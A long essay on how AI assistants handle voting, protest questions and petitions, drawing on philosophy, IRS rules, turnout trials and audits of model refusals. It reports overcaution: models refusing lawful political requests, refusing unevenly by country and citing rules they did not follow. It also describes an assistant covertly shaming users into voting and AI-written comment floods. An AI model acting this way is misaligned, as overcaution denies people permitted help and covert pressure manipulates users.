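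Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) imagine AI agents as "advocates mobilizing collective power against corporate or governmental overreach". But they argue that citizens must set the agenda, form a common will and make the final choice themselves, because handing these tasks to AI would undermine what makes them worthwhile.

### Is there a duty to vote?

If people have a duty to vote, urging them to do it is like reminding them to pay their taxes. Most citizens of democracies believe in some such duty, and so do most moral and political philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016). Jason Brennan, who wrote the entry, disagrees with them and calls the arguments for the duty "surprisingly weak" in *Is There a Duty to Vote?* (2011).

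The main difficulty is that one vote almost never decides an election. Political scientists often say that a person will vote if

pB + D > C

where p is the chance that the vote decides the result, B is how much better the preferred candidate would be, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and C is the cost in time and effort. In an American presidential election, p may be about 1 in 10 million in a very close state and far less in a safe one.

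Suppose the better candidate would leave each of 300 million people $100 better off, and one vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the election. The expected benefit of that vote is a thousandth of a cent to the voter, which is less than the bus fare to the polling place, but $3,000 to the country as a whole. Voting can therefore be worthwhile for the sake of others even when the voter's own gain doesn't justify it, provided that the voter has picked the better candidate, since a vote for the worse one does just as much expected harm.

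*Voting as a Duty of Common Pursuit* (Maskivker, 2021) defends a duty to vote that does not depend on p. One person's taxes make no noticeable difference to the state either, yet few people think this excuses them from paying. Maskivker also describes a man beating a passenger on a train. No single rider can be sure of stopping him, but all of them together could do it easily, so each has a duty to join in. Similarly, citizens can protect one another from bad government only by acting together, and each should do a fair share because it takes little effort.

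Critics reply that people can help others in many ways, and that someone who spends election day at a food bank has done their part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Maskivker answers that people can do both, since voting takes a well-informed citizen so little time. In *Which Elections?*, Rusavuk (2023) objects that a duty to vote in every election would take much more time, and that limiting the duty to some elections causes problems too.

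Brennan accepts a duty not to vote carelessly. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Ethics of Voting* quotes his complaint that bad voters "pollute democracy with their votes". He compares this to joining a firing squad of 100 people about to shoot a child, which would be wrong even though one more bullet would change nothing. Maskivker agrees with him about careless votes and defends only a duty to vote with information and care. They disagree about whether a well-informed citizen may stay home.

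An assistant that tells everyone "just vote" therefore gives some people advice that both of them reject. Helping a hesitant user find out about the candidates is safer, because it makes a careful vote easier. Claude sped up Rikki Powers' research, which made it much easier for him to meet the duty Maskivker describes, provided that Claude had its facts right. The assistant should not present that duty as a fact. If a user asks, it can say that most people believe in such a duty and explain why some philosophers don't.

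### Encouragement that favours one side

A voting reminder that names no party can still help one if the people who receive it lean towards that party. Suppose an assistant reminds a million users in one state and raises their turnout by one percentage point. That adds 10,000 votes, and if they split 55 to 45, one party gains 1,000 votes on the other, even though the assistant treated every user alike.

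American charities have long faced this problem. To keep their tax exemption, they must stay out of campaigns for or against candidates, but they may encourage people to vote. *Rev. Rul. 2007–41* (2007), a ruling by the US tax agency, explains the difference with 21 invented cases. In one, a charity is allowed to run a voter registration booth at a state fair, with signs that give only its name, the election date and the offer to register.

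In another case, an environmental charity phones voters to ask for their views. If a voter agrees with the incumbent, the caller thanks them and ends the call. If a voter agrees with the challenger, who is campaigning on the environment, the caller stresses the importance of voting and offers a lift to the polls. The IRS treats this as campaigning, although in its description the caller never asks anyone to vote for the challenger.

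A charity's voter registration work does not break the rule against campaign intervention just because it helps one side more. In *The Restriction of Political Campaign Intervention by Section 501(c)(3) Tax-Exempt Organizations*, the IRS objects to registration work that shows evidence of bias and has "the effect of favoring" a candidate. According to Caplin & Drysdale's legal handbook *Playing by the Rules*, charities may try to raise voting among disadvantaged or excluded groups, even though such groups may well favor one side. The test is why the charity chose those people. AI companies could adopt the same test and allow a reminder only if the user's politics played no part in the decision to send it.

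Encouraging people equally, whatever their politics, is harder for an assistant than for a volunteer at a fair, who knows nothing about the people walking past. An assistant may have notes on a user's opinions going back months. It could urge progressive users to vote but accept it when a conservative says they won't bother, and neither would see the other's conversation. Auditors could adapt Anthropic's paired prompts to detect this by having two test users say they might not vote, one after asking about gun rights and the other after asking about abortion rights.

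A reminder to vote can also become campaigning because of what comes before it. In another of the IRS's cases, the chairman of a conservation charity tells a meeting to "do your duty in the election and vote for Candidate W". The appeal to duty would have been fine without the name. If Claude had advised Mia Taylor to choose Karen Bass and then told her to be sure to vote, it would also have combined an endorsement with an appeal to vote. An assistant that has just named a candidate should leave out the reminder.

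### Who gains if the assistant says nothing

Where voting is voluntary, people who are richer, older or more educated vote more than others. An assistant that discusses voting only when asked helps the people who think to ask, and they probably already vote more than most.

There is weaker evidence than one might expect for the usual worry that politicians then look after voters and neglect everyone else. Compulsory voting raises turnout considerably, but according to Brennan's encyclopedia entry, political scientists have not been able to show that it leads to more egalitarian policies. Brennan opposes compulsory voting, so other scholars may read the studies differently. Still, if requiring everyone to vote has no clear effect on policy, an assistant's encouragement is unlikely to have one.

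The better argument against silence is that it can harm the individual user. Someone who wanted to vote might be unable to because they didn't know they had to register again after moving house. One sentence from the assistant could have prevented that.

### Helping people hold power to account

If an assistant actively supports democracy, someone has to decide which officials need challenging. A governing party will see an assistant that urges people to resist the government as part of the opposition. Limiting such support to countries with weak institutions would not solve this, because the company would have to decide which countries qualify. Users in those countries also face the greatest risk if the authorities read their conversations.

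Much of this position still holds if the assistant waits for the user to bring up taking part. Supporters and opponents of the bus line both need to know who makes the decision, when the hearing is, how to request the county's cost estimates and how to start a residents' group. An assistant can tell both sides this without choosing a cause. Enríquez and colleagues propose judging civic AI by whether it leads to informed and representative discussion rather than by engagement. This is a useful safeguard because a company that counted how many users it had "activated" would have a reason to pester them.

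### Librarians, teachers and clerks

A librarian will help anyone fill in a registration form or find a voter guide, but doesn't normally ask borrowers whether they plan to vote. A teacher may well urge the 18-year-olds in a class to register, because preparing pupils for citizenship is part of the job. But the whole class hears it, and parents can complain if the lesson turns partisan. An assistant hasn't been given that job, and usually no one else hears what it says to a user.

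A clerk in a government office is a closer model for an assistant. In most American states, the National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires offices that issue driving licences or handle welfare claims to offer people the chance to register to vote. Applicants are free to decline, and welfare staff may not try to influence their choice of party or discourage them from registering. The law goes further than the AI companies' published rules, which do not require assistants to make such an offer, but it does not require clerks to urge anyone to register.

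An assistant could do the same when voting is relevant to the task. For example, a checklist for moving house should include updating voter registration, along with redirecting the post and changing the electricity account. A user who doesn't want to vote can skip that item.

### What raised turnout in Michigan

A line on a checklist probably has a small effect, and stronger methods exist. Gerber, Green and Larimer randomly assigned 180,002 households to receive one of four mailings or none before Michigan's August 2006 primary (*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, 2008). All four told people to do their civic duty and vote. The second added that researchers would be studying their turnout. The third showed who in the household had voted in two elections in 2004, and the fourth showed the neighbours' records as well. The last two promised an updated chart after the election.

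| Mailing | Turnout | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | – |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| Civic duty, and researchers are watching | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| Civic duty, and the household's own record | 34.5% | 4.8 |
| Civic duty, and the neighbours' records too | 37.8% | 8.1 |

One ordinary mailing usually raises turnout by less than a percentage point. The mailing that showed neighbours' voting records raised it about as much as a canvasser at the door, and cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for canvassing. Gerber and colleagues divide D, the satisfaction of doing one's duty, into a private part and a part that depends on other people finding out, and they found that the second part had a much stronger effect.

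The trial was very large and used official turnout records, so the result is solid for that election, but it is less certain for others because this was a low-profile primary. The researchers also excluded everyone who did not vote in November 2004, so the trial cannot show whether the mailings would get habitual non-voters to vote. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports that a historic presidential contest later overshadowed the effect.

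The trial also shows how easily a neutral message can favor one party through the choice of who receives it. The Democratic primary had almost no contested races, so the researchers left out households that were likely to vote in it. That made sense for an experiment, but a civic group that did the same would have sent its appeal to duty mainly to people likely to vote in the Republican primary.

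Many people who received the neighbours' records phoned the senders and demanded to be taken off the list. Gerber and colleagues say they do not advocate shaming. But an assistant could easily copy the method. With web access, it might look up a user's public voting record and tell her that she had skipped the last two elections, or say that it would ask her on 4 November whether she had voted.

This would probably get some people to vote, but it would be worse than the mailing. A letter comes once, and the recipient can show it to a reporter. An assistant may talk to the same person every day, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that it tailors its answers to each user, usually in private. It could use things the user had mentioned for other reasons, such as a fear of disappointing her father. Outsiders could not check whether it pressured both parties'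 supporters equally. Users who expected a scolding might also stop asking about voting, even when they needed to know a deadline.

A better method is to help people plan how they will act, which was one of the more effective ways to get signatures in the petition experiments. If a user says she wants to vote, an assistant can help her choose a time, check the route and find her identification. This makes voting easier and serves a goal she already had.

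### Rules that forbid only discouragement

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict discouragement of voting but don't require encouragement. This makes more sense as a way to protect the user's choice than as a way to raise turnout, because a missing reminder can keep someone from voting just as a discouraging remark can. An assistant that says nothing leaves the choice to the user, unlike someone who tricks a voter into staying home. If companies had to encourage voting, they would also have to decide which elections deserve a reminder, how often and in which countries.

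In 2024, OpenAI barred applications from claiming that a vote is meaningless. That rule is hard to apply to honest arguments that come close to this claim, such as Brennan's point that a single vote seldom changes anything. An assistant should summarize Brennan's argument for a student who asks. An app that sends the same argument to young voters in one district two days before an election is different, because whoever runs it is trying to stop those people from voting. Assistants should also be honest when they encourage voting, so they shouldn't tell a user that a lopsided race is close, even if that might get the user to the polls.

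### A user who says that voting is pointless

In late September, a resident of the county with the bus-line tax tells an assistant, "Voting is pointless. My state always goes the same way."

A restrained assistant might reply, "Whether to vote is your decision. If your state is that one-sided, your vote is very unlikely to change who wins the Senate seat. I can go through the arguments for and against voting anyway, if you're interested."

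An assistant that encourages voting might reply, "You're probably right about the Senate race. But the bus-line tax is on the same ballot, and only a few thousand people will vote on it, so your vote is much more likely to affect that result. To vote, you need to register on the county's site by 5 October. I can explain the arguments for and against the tax first, if you'd like."

An assistant built for active support might reply, "Please don't give up! Politicians are counting on people like you to stay home, and every vote matters. Will you promise me you'll vote on 3 November? I can also help you get your neighbours together and put pressure on the commissioners."

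The restrained reply is accurate and puts no pressure on the resident. But it treats the remark only as an opinion, when the resident may also be mistaken about what is on the ballot. A resident thinking only of the Senate race could miss a vote on a tax they would have to pay.

The encouraging reply corrects the mistake and concedes the part that is true. The odds are better on the bus line, but how much better is open to dispute. A model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Barnett puts the chance of casting the deciding vote at no less than one divided by the number of voters, or at least 1 in 4,000 if 4,000 people vote, though critics question how realistic the model is. The reply steers the resident slightly by picking out a reason to vote. The offer to explain both sides partly offsets this and answers Brennan's worry about careless votes. Because the Washington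 Post found errors in chatbots' voter guides, the assistant should check the ballot on the county's site before mentioning the tax.

The activist reply might well produce the most votes, since a promise is a mild form of the pressure that worked in Michigan. But "every vote matters" doesn't address the resident's point about a one-sided state, and the reply gives no evidence for its claim about politicians. The offer to organise the neighbours could help someone with a complaint about the commissioners, but this resident hasn't mentioned one.

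A sycophantic assistant might say, "You're right, don't bother." This is the worst reply because it endorses the user's mistake instead of correcting it.

The encouraging reply is the best here, but people who call voting pointless can mean different things. Someone who dislikes every candidate may want to hear about the smaller parties. Someone in a country where the government fixes the result may be right, and an assistant should tell them what election observers have found instead of sending a registration link. If the meaning is unclear, the assistant can ask whether the user means this race or voting in general. If the user says they have thought about it and are staying home, the assistant should accept that and not bring it up again later.

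## What should an assistant do with questions about protest?

A wrong answer about a protest can get someone arrested, whereas a wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting. The right answer about a protest also varies more, since it can depend on the city, the route, what people plan to carry and the citizenship of the person asking.

### What people need to know before they go

The simplest question is whether a march needs a permit. In England and Wales nobody needs permission to march, but the organiser must normally give the police six clear days' written notice. A rally that stays in one place needs no notice. Many American cities require a permit for a march that blocks the street, but not for one that stays on the pavement. An assistant should distinguish notice from permission, name the office to contact, and explain what to do if the deadline has passed. Mistakes can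 lead an organiser to risk prosecution by not filing a required notice, or people to call off a lawful march because they think they need a permit.

Someone who asks about their rights if the police stop them needs a few facts they can remember under stress, such as whether they must give their name, whether they can refuse a search and whom to call if arrested. The main danger is giving them an answer based on the wrong country's law. Staying silent is common advice in American guides, but an English court may draw conclusions from a suspect's silence if the suspect later relies on a fact they could have mentioned. The UK's Public Order Act 2023 also allows police in some circumstances to search people near a protest without suspecting them of anything.

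A march permit does little to protect a student on a visa from immigration penalties. In 2025 the US government revoked the visas of some foreign students over pro-Palestinian activism. A federal judge ruled that September that the policy violated the First Amendment, but by then some students had already spent weeks in detention. An assistant would therefore be wrong to tell such a student that they're fine because the march has a permit. It should mention the risk and suggest talking to an immigration lawyer or the university's adviser.

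Advice on safety and privacy is mostly common sense, such as agreeing on a meeting point, knowing two ways out, turning off face and fingerprint unlocking on the phone, and asking before posting pictures of other people's faces. Peaceful protesters need all of this, so there is little reason to refuse it. The conversation itself is a less obvious risk, because the AI company may store it and a court may order the company to hand it over. The assistant should warn users in dangerous places about this before they type out names and plans.

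Organisers need more than participants do, including a route, stewards, first aid and a leaflet. They also carry more of the legal risk, so an assistant should explain their duties before helping with slogans.

The hardest question is whether to break a law on purpose. An assistant can explain the likely charge, the maximum and usual penalties, the effect on a job or a visa, and lawful ways to make the same point. A sycophantic assistant might encourage a 19-year-old to do something that leads to a criminal record, and one that helped with every plan might get a bystander hurt.

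### What counts as civil disobedience

The best-known definition of civil disobedience comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious but political breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. In his account, the people who do it accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general.

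The students who sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960 fit this definition. They acted openly, hurt nobody and stayed in their seats. A man who beats up a councillor over the bus-line tax doesn't fit it, because he is violent. Neither does a woman who wrecks the diggers at night and goes home, because she doesn't act publicly. This is true whether or not damaging property counts as violence, which philosophers dispute.

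An assistant can use a practical sign, which is whether the people planning an action want it to be public. Asking for a lawyer's phone number or help with a press statement fits a sit-in, while asking where the security cameras are fits sabotage.

The sign is less reliable under a dictatorship. Rawls was writing about a nearly just democracy, in which protesters can appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Where the police torture people, organisers have good reason to hide. The philosopher Candice Delmas argues that even in democracies, some disobedience that is not civil in Rawls's sense, such as secretly helping migrants, can be justified. An act can also meet Rawls's definition and still be wrong. He thought civil disobedience was justified mainly against clear and serious injustice, after ordinary appeals had failed, and a sales tax is very unlikely to meet that standard.

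Current models seem to make little use of such distinctions. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. In most of them, the rule was plainly unjust, came from an illegitimate authority or deserved an exception. Across 18 model configurations, the models declined 75% of these requests, and 60% of those that required no dangerous knowledge. In more than half of these refusals, the model discussed what was wrong with the rule but still didn't help. Grok 4 helped most often, with 58% of the unjustified rules, but it also helped people evade a third of the justified ones.

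Civil disobedience is only one of the study's 34 reasons for breaking a rule, and it has no separate score. An answer also counts as unhelpful if it offers legal alternatives but no way around the rule. For someone thinking about a sit-in, an honest account of the charges and the alternatives could be the most useful reply, so the 75% figure probably overstates how badly models would serve protesters.

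### One sign in three capitals

Suppose a woman asks whether she may stand alone outside parliament with a sign that says "Stop the war".

In London she may, and she doesn't have to tell anyone first. Chaining herself to the railings may be the offence of "locking on" under the Public Order Act 2023 if it causes or could cause serious disruption. The assistant can answer yes and mention this offence only if she brings up chaining herself.

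Someone who wants to protest alone in Singapore needs a police permit, because the law there treats even one person promoting a cause in public as an assembly. Citizens can demonstrate without a permit at Speakers' Corner, a spot in a public park, but foreigners cannot. The assistant should explain how to apply for a permit, mention Speakers' Corner and ask whether the user is a citizen.

In Moscow the law on assemblies has long allowed one person to picket alone without giving notice, so an assistant that looked up only that law would say yes. But since 2022 Russia has punished people for "discrediting" its armed forces, and a second offence within a year can mean prison. Police have detained people for signs much milder than hers. The assistant should first tell her what is likely to happen to her, then explain the law.

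The assistant has to know where she is, since the same question has three different answers. It should ask for the city instead of guessing from the language, since a Russian speaker may live in Berlin. It also needs current sources. In 2023 the British government lowered the level of disruption at which police could restrict a march. The High Court struck the change down in 2024 and the Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in 2025, so an assistant relying on an article from 2023 would give the wrong threshold.

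### What assistants refuse

Almost nothing is known about how well assistants answer these questions. No published audit seems to have graded their answers about permits, police powers or safety at protests. Researchers have mostly measured whether models will help with political speech and organising at all. The election tests that Anthropic described in April 2026 cover candidates, voting and election administration. The company is also working with three outside organisations to review how Claude handles free expression, which may eventually fill part of the gap.

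In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 lawful, nonviolent political requests, each in three versions that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. They sent them in English to four Chinese and four American models. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Where the request is set | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
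| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A democracy outside China | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

When the researchers asked for help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city, the Chinese model Kimi gave them a detailed plan. When they made the same request about Chinese cities, it refused and pointed them to official channels.

The Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests for criticism. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. This fits earlier research on Chinese censors, who often left angry posts online but removed those that could mobilise people.

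The American models' refusals are easy to overlook because their average refusal rate is low. Nearly all were responses to requests to organise people in China, and the published figures imply that the models refused about 45% of those. Caution makes some sense, since organisers there can go to prison. But a refusal doesn't explain the danger to someone who may not know about it, or help an exile who is already safe.

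When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers avoided the request without refusing it, compared with 2% in English. A test that counts only refusals would therefore miss many unhelpful replies.

Models also refuse requests to criticise some governments more often than others. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested eight American and two Chinese models from an Australian internet address in March for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the leaders and institutions of ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about the five places where people can criticise the authorities freely, and 34% of requests about the five that punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey).

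Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. Its refusal to write one about Turkey's president included the claim that the rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country," though its other answers did not follow that rule. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write a flyer or a limerick, so the caution is not inherent to the technology.

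The Board also asked a yes-or-no question about whether there were good reasons to join a protest. The models that answered were more likely to say no when the government was repressive, often because of the danger to the protester. It is sensible to warn about the danger, but wrong to answer no because of it, since a protest can be both dangerous and well justified.

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, found that models had become more open. It gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests each. Grok 4 answered all of them and Alibaba's Qwen 53%. Claude's share rose from 36% in early 2024 to 73%, and Gemini's from 46% to 91%. The models were generally more likely to explain a view than to write a Facebook post promoting it, just as most of the Board's models were more likely to write a limerick than a flyer. Models are less likely to help as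 a text gets closer to action, which is a problem for protesters, who mostly need flyers.

Only the Chinese models refused even to explain a view, and always on subjects sensitive in China, including the 1989 massacre of protesters around Tiananmen Square. *R1dacted* (2025) records DeepSeek's R1 declining to discuss the square's historical significance on the grounds that it was designed to be "helpful and harmless". Chinese law requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. But none of these studies can show how much the law, the training text or a company's own caution contributes to the refusals.

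SpeechMap, an open project that tracks which controversial requests models will help with, reports that about 64% of all the answers it collected were complete, 28% were refusals and 7% were evasive. These totals combine many models and all of the project's subjects, including protest, so they are weak evidence of how a current assistant would treat a protester.

### Whose rules should win?

In Thailand, insulting the king can lead to up to 15 years in prison. Gemini 3 Pro cited that law when it refused the Board's request for a flyer, although the request came from Australia, which has no such law. The assistant could have followed a country's law, its maker's policy or international human rights standards, and people disagree about which should come first.

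One argument for following local law is that companies have to obey it wherever they do business, and may have staff there whom the police can arrest. Another is that in a democracy, voters and their representatives have a better claim than a company in California to decide how much disruption a march may cause. This second argument is much weaker for a law that protects rulers from criticism. It also leaves open which country's law applies when a user in Brisbane asks about a protest in Bangkok.

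A company can apply its own policy everywhere, and users can read it in advance. But the large American companies' published rules hardly mention protest, as their election announcements showed. The Oversight Board also found that models cited rules that apparently did not exist.

Human rights standards have the advantage that neither the company nor the government under criticism wrote them alone. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects expression and peaceful assembly. The UN committee that interprets it said in 2020 that having to ask permission undermines the right of assembly, and that the right can cover nonviolent civil disobedience. Under UN principles for business, companies should look for ways to honour human rights when local rules conflict with those rights. According to The Future of Free Speech, Google, Anthropic and Meta have committed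 to these standards.

These standards are limited because the treaty binds states, not companies, and allows restrictions that are necessary for public order. Judges can spend years deciding whether a ban on one march was necessary, but an assistant would have to decide in seconds with only the user's account of the facts.

Explaining a law is different from enforcing it, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. An assistant should always explain the local law and what could happen to the user. It can then use human rights standards to decide what it will help with, so it would write the flyer in Brisbane and add a warning about travel to Thailand. If a government forces the company to withhold something, the company can withhold it only in that country, as social media companies do when they block a post in one country. The Board wants companies to tell the user when this happens and to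 name the law.

That kind of notice matters because users can't work it out for themselves. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, an opinion piece, describes how the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The model came back 19 days later with filters that the Commerce Department had reviewed in private. The only filters the government is known to have negotiated concerned cybersecurity, and SpeechMap's early tests found only small changes in what the model would say. The piece argues that outsiders can no longer tell which limits the company chose and which the government imposed. Nothing suggests that any government has used such talks to restrict help with protests in the United States, but users would have trouble noticing if one did.

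### Four requests

A woman in Leeds asks on Thursday whether the march she has planned for Saturday needs a permit. The assistant should answer in full, because the request is lawful and the most likely harm is a wrong or incomplete answer. It should tell her, "You don't need permission, but you should have given West Yorkshire Police six clear days' notice. The law makes an exception only when earlier notice wasn't reasonably practicable, so a march you've been planning for weeks may not qualify. You could hold a rally in one place instead, which needs no notice. Either way, I'd call the police today."

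A student asks for a flyer criticising the king of Thailand. If she is in Brisbane, the assistant should write it and mention that Thai authorities could prosecute her if she later goes to Thailand. If she is in Bangkok, it should first warn her about the possible sentence and the traces that chats and printers leave, then ask whether she wants to go on. The criticism is equally legitimate in both places, but in Bangkok a flyer provided without a warning could send her to prison. If the company that runs the assistant can't legally provide the flyer there, the assistant should say that the law is why.

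Suppose a residents' group wants to sit in the council chamber until the members postpone a vote on closing the library. This comes close to Rawls's definition of civil disobedience, since the group will act openly and peacefully and expects the police to remove it. The assistant should explain the possible charges, suggest talking to a solicitor, and help write the statement that the group will read out. It should also ask whether the group has tried the public comment period, which carries no risk of a criminal record. It should not help the group get past security or barricade the doors, because that could trap people inside. A strict reading of the makers' rules on illicit aims and disrupted civic processes may forbid even helping with the statement. If so, the assistant should say which part it can't help with and still explain the law.

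A climate group plans to sit across the main road past a hospital at eight on Monday morning, and asks where to place people so that the police take as long as possible to clear them. The assistant should decline to plan this, but the group should know that under the Public Order Act 2023, people who deliberately cause significant delays on a major English road can get up to 12 months in prison unless they have a reasonable excuse. The sit-in in the council chamber was illegal too, so illegality can't be the whole reason for the different reply. Another reason is that the road protest would put strangers at risk, including someone in an ambulance, while the people in the council chamber mostly put themselves at risk and inconvenience the body whose decision they oppose.

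Defenders of the blockade could reply that polite marches get ignored and that many successful movements stopped traffic. Blocking a road is not violence, and the UN committee agrees, so the assistant should not treat the group as terrorists or refuse to discuss that history. It can suggest a march along the same road with proper notice, so that the police can divert traffic and keep a way open for ambulances. The group would still get its crowd on the road but would lose the shock of an unannounced blockade, which may have been what it wanted most.

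## When does help with petitions and letters become a flood?

Most people who want to change a council's mind sign a petition, write to an official or comment on a proposed rule. An assistant can help with all of these.

A mother who learned English as an adult may have a better reason than anyone to keep the library branch open, but feel too embarrassed by her spelling to write to the commissioners. She can now explain her reason to an AI assistant in Vietnamese and have a clear English letter a minute later. Kreps and Kriner (2023) acknowledge in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that such help could strengthen civic engagement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection adds in *SB 1159* (2026), its analysis of a California bill, that AI tools may be especially valuable to people with disabilities.

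Assistants can also save people time by explaining procedures. Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, England, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours on the planning system when they opposed turning a building near their home into a mosque. They then designed Objector, a service that scans a planning application for grounds to object and writes the letter in minutes. Objector saves people in the same position hundreds of hours, but it also makes objecting easy for everyone who mildly dislikes a building, and planning officers have to read all the letters.

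### What effort used to tell an official

Officials can't see how strongly people feel, so they judge by what people are willing to do. Someone who barely cares about the library won't give up an evening to write about it. A commissioner used to learn from a letter both what the writer thought and that the writer cared enough to spend the evening on it. Economists call this a costly signal, because it is informative only as long as sending it takes effort.

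Suppose 200 residents care a great deal about the library and 4,000 care a little. If a letter takes an evening to write, half of the first group and 1% of the second might write one. The commissioners get 140 letters, 71% of them from people who care a great deal. If a letter takes one minute, 60% of the first group and 30% of the second might write. The commissioners then get 1,320 letters, about nine times as many, although nobody's opinion has changed. Only 9% of those letters come from people who care a great deal.

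The effort of writing a letter also helped officials judge how many people had written. Organisers have long been able to send thousands of form letters, but staff could see that they were identical and discount them. Fifty differently worded letters were decent evidence of fifty writers, because hardly anyone would write fifty alone. A language model can produce fifty different letters as easily as fifty copies. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote the California bill, asked in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

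Letters were never a very good signal of conviction, though, because they also reflected spare time and fluency. A retired lawyer who slightly dislikes the bus line might write three pages, while a nurse on night shifts who depends on it writes nothing. When AI helps people like the nurse write, the letters become more representative.

The argument also applies better to elected politicians than to regulators. ACUS (2021), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explains that US law requires federal agencies to let the public offer "data, views, or arguments" on a proposed rule. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot* that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. One comment that identifies a mistake in the cost estimate should matter more than 10,000 that only state opposition. A flood hurts regulators mainly by making that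 one comment take longer to find.

### Letters to 7,200 legislators

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether politicians could tell AI-written letters from human ones, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote more letters based on those. The researchers then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators and counted the replies.

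Legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI letters, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). The reply rates were about the same on gun control, health and education, but on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the rate for AI letters was about 4 percentage points lower. Some of the AI letters contained obvious slips, including one that began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father".

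GPT-3 is obsolete, and current models rarely make that kind of mistake, so the small gap has probably closed. But a reply shows only that an office thought a letter worth answering, not that the legislator read it or changed a vote. The experiment also sent each legislator only four or five emails, so it tested whether one AI letter can pass as a constituent's. It didn't test what happens when 5,000 arrive in a week.

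### What happened on Change.org

Change.org, the largest petition site, offers a test of whether making writing easier always produces a flood. It added a "write with AI" tool in 2023, launching it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay as a natural experiment. Drawing on 1.5 million petitions, it compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia, so that any trend common to all four would cancel out.

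The researchers estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries that had the tool. The median petition grew by 49%, from 110 words to about 164, and petitions became 23% more similar to one another. Titles used plain verbs such as "stop" less often, and "implement" and "establish" more often.

The number of people starting petitions did not change detectably, and the petitions did not do better. The share that drew a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so the tool may have had no effect. A separate comparison of people who wrote two petitions is even weaker evidence of harm, because second petitions did worse both for writers who gained access to the tool in between and for writers who had it for both.

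Independent raters nevertheless found the petitions written with access to AI better written and more persuasive. Before the tool was introduced, better-written petitions had tended to get more support. Afterwards that link weakened or reversed, as the signalling argument would lead us to expect once good writing no longer shows that the writer did any work. There are other possible reasons. The new titles were less specific, and Corpus and colleagues suggest that people who feel less ownership of a petition may not share it.

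Among 2,697 people whose first petition drew no comments, those with access to the AI tool did no better on their second than those without it. That is disappointing for anyone who hopes AI helps weak writers most. But a petition can fail for reasons unrelated to its prose, and it has to attract strangers, while the mother writing about the library needs only one commissioner to understand her.

### Floods with and without AI

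The largest known flood of fake comments happened without a language model. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments when it asked for views on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million were fake, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. A college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, in favour of the rules.

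On the other side, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments, or about 49 cents each. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the coalition's contractors were supposed to collect real comments by offering prizes such as gift cards. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The attorney general found no evidence that the providers had direct knowledge of the fraud (Fortune, 2021).

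Three contractors paid over $4 million in total. According to SecureWorld, firms had also produced more than a million fake comments for other proposed rules and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions. Three more paid $615,000 in 2023 for using people's identities without their consent (Insurance Journal, 2023).

The fakes were easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. In 2021, Farrell and Schneier warned in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that AI would remove this clue. But AI would not have hidden the use of stolen names, because an investigator could still phone the people named.

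In 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator considered fees starting at $100 on new gas furnaces and $50 on new gas water heaters. Items on its agenda usually attract fewer than six comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises "AI-powered" advocacy. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times story reprinted by Government Technology, reports that agency insiders said the emails almost certainly influenced the decision.

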